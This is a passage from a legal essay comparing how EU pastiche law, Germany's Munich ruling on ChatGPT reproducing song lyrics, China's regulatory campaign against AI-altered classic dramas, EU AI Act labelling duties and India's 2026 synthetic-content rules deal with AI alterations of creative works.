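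The objective test weakens one of the Munich court's reasons for rejecting the defence. The judges had said that a language model has no personality to express and so cannot engage artistically with a song. After *Pelham II*, a court should look at the output rather than the mind behind it. The case comment *From Sampling to Generative AI* (2026) argues that the exception may therefore cover some AI outputs. It names the three-step test as a possible limit. Under that test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the work's normal exploitation and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests.

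OpenAI would probably still lose on the lyrics. ChatGPT presented them as the actual words of the songs, and a reader who knows "Männer" would see the changes as mistakes rather than a tribute. A fan would have a good case for a version of a tragedy in which the dead hero wakes up and complains about the script. A re-edit that smoothly replaces the last three minutes and keeps the rest of the film is harder to defend, because viewers may not recognise any creative dialogue with the original.

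The pastiche exception is part of European Union law on economic rights. National law governs integrity claims, so the exception does not automatically defeat them. German law permits the changes that a pastiche requires. French law prevents an author from forbidding a pastiche that follows the rules of the genre, and this seems to rule out objections based on moral rights as well.

The author's interests can still count. In *Deckmyn* (2014), a politician from a Flemish nationalist party had adapted a comic-book cover to attack immigration policy. The Court of Justice held that the rights holders had a legitimate interest in not having the comic associated with a discriminatory message. A court might use the same reasoning against an AI re-edit that turned an anti-racist film into a racist one, even if it was obviously a pastiche.

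### What filters and takedown orders can stop

After the Munich ruling, a provider can comply by filtering or restricting outputs, buying a licence or retraining its model, according to the law firm article *Germany* (Conventus Law). The simplest filter compares each answer with a list of protected texts and blocks matches. It works well against exact copying but less well against distortion, because the more ChatGPT alters a lyric, the less closely it matches the listed text.

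A provider could set the filter to catch looser matches, but the filter would also block more lawful answers, such as a parody or a critic's discussion of the song. Software cannot easily detect whether an author has agreed to a change or whether a clip is a pastiche. European law already requires large video-sharing platforms to ensure that their copyright filters do not block lawful pastiches.

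A licence may protect integrity better than a filter. If OpenAI had permission to use the lyrics, ChatGPT could look up the correct text in a database and quote it, so it would be much less likely to invent verses. The lyricists would also earn money.

Retraining is the most thorough and most expensive remedy. OpenAI told the court that researchers did not yet know how to make a model unlearn a particular text. The judges accepted that no method prevents memorised or invented answers in every case, but they did not think this excused the company. They wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works. OpenAI warned that an injunction might force it to close its German service. The judges replied that the company could buy a licence and that Germans could use other companies' models.

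Takedown orders work on individual copies. A court can make a platform remove a clip and may also forbid close variants, as the Munich injunction does by covering partial and reworked lyrics. If a foreign site ignores the order, an Indian court can add government departments to the case so that internet providers block the site. But the block only affects access from India, and users can post the clip again elsewhere under a different name.

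For a director, the timing of a court order may matter more than its reach. An altered ending attracts most of its viewers in the first few days, when people are arguing about it online. A takedown a month later removes the altered version but probably does little to change what those viewers think of the film. A court can ban a studio's version before its release, as the Paris judges did with the coloured *Asphalt Jungle*, but viewers don't announce their re-edits in advance.

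## China's campaign against AI-altered classics: rules enforced by a regulator

China deals with viewers' re-edits mainly through a regulator. The National Radio and Television Administration, which oversees broadcasting and online video, ordered platforms to find and remove videos that broke its rules on AI-altered classics. In November 2026 alone, some major Chinese platforms removed nearly 9,400 of these videos, and no author had to sue. This is much quicker than a lawsuit, but it lets the state rather than the author decide what counts as distortion.

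### The notice of December 2024

On 8 December 2024 the administration issued a notice about a surge of AI clips that put characters from well-known dramas into absurd scenes. Global Times' *Chinese radio and TV admin orders cleanup of AI-generated parodies* (2024) describes one clip in which the struggle for the throne in *Empresses in the Palace* becomes a gunfight. In others, Lin Daiyu, the delicate heroine of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, boxes, and the Buddhist monk from *Journey to the West* accepts a girl's proposal.

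The administration told platforms to remove such videos, control the AI tools on their services and label AI-generated content. The Communist Party newspaper 人民日报 (*People's Daily*, 2026) adds that platforms had to change their recommendation algorithms so that fewer people saw infringing clips. The administration objected on both copyright and political grounds. The Korea Times' *China stamps out tech misuse to preserve national literature and ideology* (2024) describes the notice as a defence of classic literature against misuse that Beijing thinks could endanger its "leading ideology".

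The notice evidently did not stop the clips, because a year later the administration announced a nationwide campaign.

### The campaign of 2026

The campaign began on 1 January 2026 and was due to last a month. According to CGTN (2025), the international arm of China's state television, it covered television dramas drawn from the Four Great Classical Novels, from historical and revolutionary themes, and from the lives of heroes and role models. The four novels are the two already mentioned, *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Water Margin*. Platforms had to remove AI versions that:

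- seriously departed from the spirit or characters of the original
- promoted violence, vulgarity or "distorted values", or undermined public morality
- misused or distorted Chinese culture in a way that misled people about history or national identity

Platforms also had to remove disturbing animations of children's cartoon characters. They had to suspend accounts that repeatedly broke the rules, according to *AI 'remix' videos may violate law* (Cao, 2026).

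Platforms removed more than 23,000 videos and penalised over 100 accounts in the first month, and had removed nearly 29,000 videos by 31 March, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 9)* (2026). The administration made the campaign permanent from 1 February. The provincial television station 贵州广播电视台 reported nearly 13,000 removals for September in *持续整治“AI魔改”，9月清理违规视频近13000条* (2026). Li Zheng (李峥), a reporter for state television, reported more than 11,000 for October in *持续整治“AI魔改” 10月清理违规视频1.1万余条* (2026) and nearly 9,400 for November in *持续整治“AI魔改” 11月清理违规视频近9400条* (2026).

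Only some of the major platforms supplied these numbers, and nobody seems to have published how many such videos people upload. The fall since September could mean that fewer people are making them or that platforms are catching fewer. Platforms penalised just over 30 accounts in each of the three months, so most people who lost a video probably kept their accounts.

According to the September report, which originated with state television, the clips keep coming because anyone can now make convincing ones cheaply and in bulk without learning to edit or dub. Platforms combine automated checks, human reviewers and source tracing, but they need time to train their detection software on the output of each new AI tool.

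### The state's standard and the author's

Chinese law also has a right of integrity, which never expires. For a television drama, the producer owns the copyright, while the director and writers keep a right to credit. A Chinese director would therefore have little more chance of suing over an altered drama than Aanand L. Rai has in India. The author of the underlying novel is in a better position to sue. Zhu Ge, a judge of the Beijing Internet Court, told the People's Daily (人民日报) that a video which badly betrays the spirit and characters of the original may infringe the novelist's right of integrity, even if its maker had permission to adapt the book.

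The four classics' authors died centuries ago. Under China's copyright regulations, the copyright authorities protect the right of integrity when an author leaves no heirs. Zhu thinks public bodies may sometimes need to bring claims over works of collective value, but that the rules for this still need to be worked out. Her suggestion resembles the heritage argument in *Sehgal*, except that the claimant would be a public body rather than the artist.

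The broadcasting regulator can act against a video even if no author has complained, and an author's approval may not protect it. Suppose the producer of *Journey to the West* licensed a clip in which the monk leads a criminal gang. Caixin describes the videos in the campaign as unauthorised, and officials would probably take less interest in a licensed one. But CGTN's list of criteria has no exemption for permission, so a platform could still have to remove the clip as vulgar or unfaithful to the original.

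The regulator's standard can also be looser than an author's. An essay in 人民日报 praises fans who used AI to dress the actors of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* in more historically accurate armour, and calls the result seamless. In France this would clearly count as altering a finished work, since its makers chose the costumes and were not consulted. The essayist sees it only as an improvement because it brings the series closer to Chinese history.

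The campaign does little for most living authors. If a novelist's story of a modern divorce becomes an AI comedy, the regulator is unlikely to act unless the video falls into one of its categories. Otherwise, the novelist would have to sue. Chinese courts can help. In December 2024 a court in Changsha ruled against a platform that offered AI editing using clips from the drama *Joy of Life*. The platform had no permission and had taken no precautions, and the court ordered it to pay 800,000 yuan (roughly $110,000) in damages and costs. That claim concerned economic rights, so the drama's director could not have brought it.

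### What the campaign gains and what it costs

The campaign's main advantage is that it can deal with thousands of small alterations. Few authors could afford to sue over each one, but under the Chinese order the platform searches for them and pays for the search. Some platforms can also act before a video spreads. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, stores identifying features of more than 11,000 short dramas so that it can block unauthorised copies.

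The campaign also addresses a real problem, since AI-altered classics can mislead children. A father surnamed Han told People's Daily that his ten-year-old son had seen online that the warlord Cao Cao fought his rival Liu Bei with a Gatling gun, and believed it. Han recognised the joke because he had read the novel and watched the 1994 series, but the AI version may be a child's first encounter with the story.

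The campaign severely restricts parody, though. The state television report condemns a clip of Lin Daiyu uprooting a willow tree, a famous feat of the burly monk Lu Zhishen in *Water Margin*. The joke depends on knowing both novels. The clip would probably pass the European test for pastiche in *Pelham II*. The report acknowledges that some people regard such videos as harmless fun.

Officials and state media say they are not banning fan works. *People's Daily* approves of a video in which the Monkey King and other characters perform rock songs in a recording studio. But platforms have to guess which videos honour a classic and which insult it, and they risk punishment only for leaving up the wrong ones, so they have an incentive to remove doubtful cases. One such case would be a clip in which Lin Daiyu recovers from her illness and marries the man she loves. It would contain nothing violent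 or vulgar, but it would undo the novel's tragedy as thoroughly as Eros undid the ending of *Raanjhanaa*.

Censorship is a more serious objection. Revolutionary history is politically sensitive in China, and the lawyer Pei Yue told the news agency Xinhua that distorting the image of heroic martyrs can be a crime. The same order covers a satire on the official account of a revolutionary hero and a crude joke about a monk, and officials are unlikely to weigh the satirist's freedom of expression as French courts now must.

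Chinese regulators have used similarly broad terms against individuals. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) reports on a campaign by the country's internet regulator against negative feeling. Within a week, four influencers with tens of millions of followers each had lost their accounts and everything they had posted. That campaign involved a different regulator and subject, but the term "distorted values" is no more precise than "negative sentiments".

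Authors also receive no money from the campaign and have no say in what it removes. A screenwriter who likes the willow-tree clip cannot use the right of integrity to ask for it to be restored.

### Labels under Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union relies on disclosure. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material. A program that cleans scratches off a film would probably be exempt, but one that generates a new ending would not.

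Deployers who publish a deep fake have a separate duty to disclose that it is one. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or manipulated material that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The scene of Kundan waking up would probably count, because it looks like genuine footage of Dhanush. Someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer under the Act, so a fan who posts an altered ending as a hobby need not disclose it. Article 50 puts no duty on a platform that merely hosts the clip.

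The disclosure duty is lighter for an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer must still disclose that the work contains generated or manipulated material, but in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". For a film, a line in the opening titles would probably be enough, but a line in the closing credits is riskier because the Act requires the information by the time viewers are first exposed to the content.

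These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to the law firm Cobalt. Content in circulation before August does not need a mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible.

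ComplianceHub gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine of that size should worry a studio more than the damages Huston's heirs received, but none of the money goes to the author. An author can complain to the national authority, which decides whether to act.

### India's rules of February 2026

India's labelling rules apply mainly to online intermediaries. On 10 February 2026, the government amended its internet rules to cover "synthetically generated information", with effect from 20 February. According to Business Today (2026), the amendments require clear labels and permanent metadata stored in the file itself. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether a video is synthetic and check the answer.

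Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* explains that an intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of another person. That covers social networks and companies that let users generate or edit material online. DSCI, an Indian data-security industry body, confirms that such companies must label the results and remove them in cases of misuse. A studio altering its own film for cinemas does not act on anyone else's behalf, so the rules would not have applied to the cinema release of *Ambikapathy*, though they would apply to platforms that carried clips of it.

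Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* describes a three-hour deadline for removing unlawful material. The deadline runs from a court order or a government notice, so a screenwriter's letter would not trigger it. The writer would first have to persuade a judge that the clip breaches section 57. Once the writer had an order, the three-hour deadline would be much faster than the 72 hours the Delhi High Court gave Google over Aishwarya Rai Bachchan's image. Individuals can also complain directly to a platform about morphed images that impersonate them, which helps actors but not directors or writers.

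| Rule | Model provider | Deployer | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's campaign | Not directly | An uploader can lose the video and the account | Must find and remove altered classics |
| Article 50, EU | Must mark AI output | Must disclose deep fakes, more discreetly in artistic works | No duty as a mere host |
| India's 2026 rules | Only if it also runs an online service for users | Covered if it runs an editing service, but not if it alters its own film | Must label synthetic material and remove unlawful content |

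A separate campaign by China's internet regulator, announced on a Hunan provincial government website, also targets distorted classics. It reaches model providers through checks on their AI models' registration, safety reviews and training data.

### Would a label have satisfied the author?

Eros labelled the new *Ambikapathy*, but Rai and Dhanush still objected because they disliked the ending itself. A compulsory label would have done little for them or for Huston's heirs.

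A label is more useful when part of a film circulates by itself. If a mark had stayed with the file, people who saw only the clip of Kundan waking up could have learned that the scene was artificial. This would have protected Rai's reputation better than the posters did, if platforms displayed the mark and users did not remove it.

The European and Indian labels disclose that someone used AI but, unlike the American labels of 1988, don't have to indicate whether the film's makers took part. A statement that Rai had not taken part would have helped him more than the word "AI", which could equally describe David Fincher's own corrections to *Se7en*.

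China also enforces labelling rules for AI content. TechNode (2026) reports that one campaign over unlabelled AI content led to penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. But a label does not exempt an altered classic from removal, because the broadcasting regulator, like Huston, objects to the change itself.
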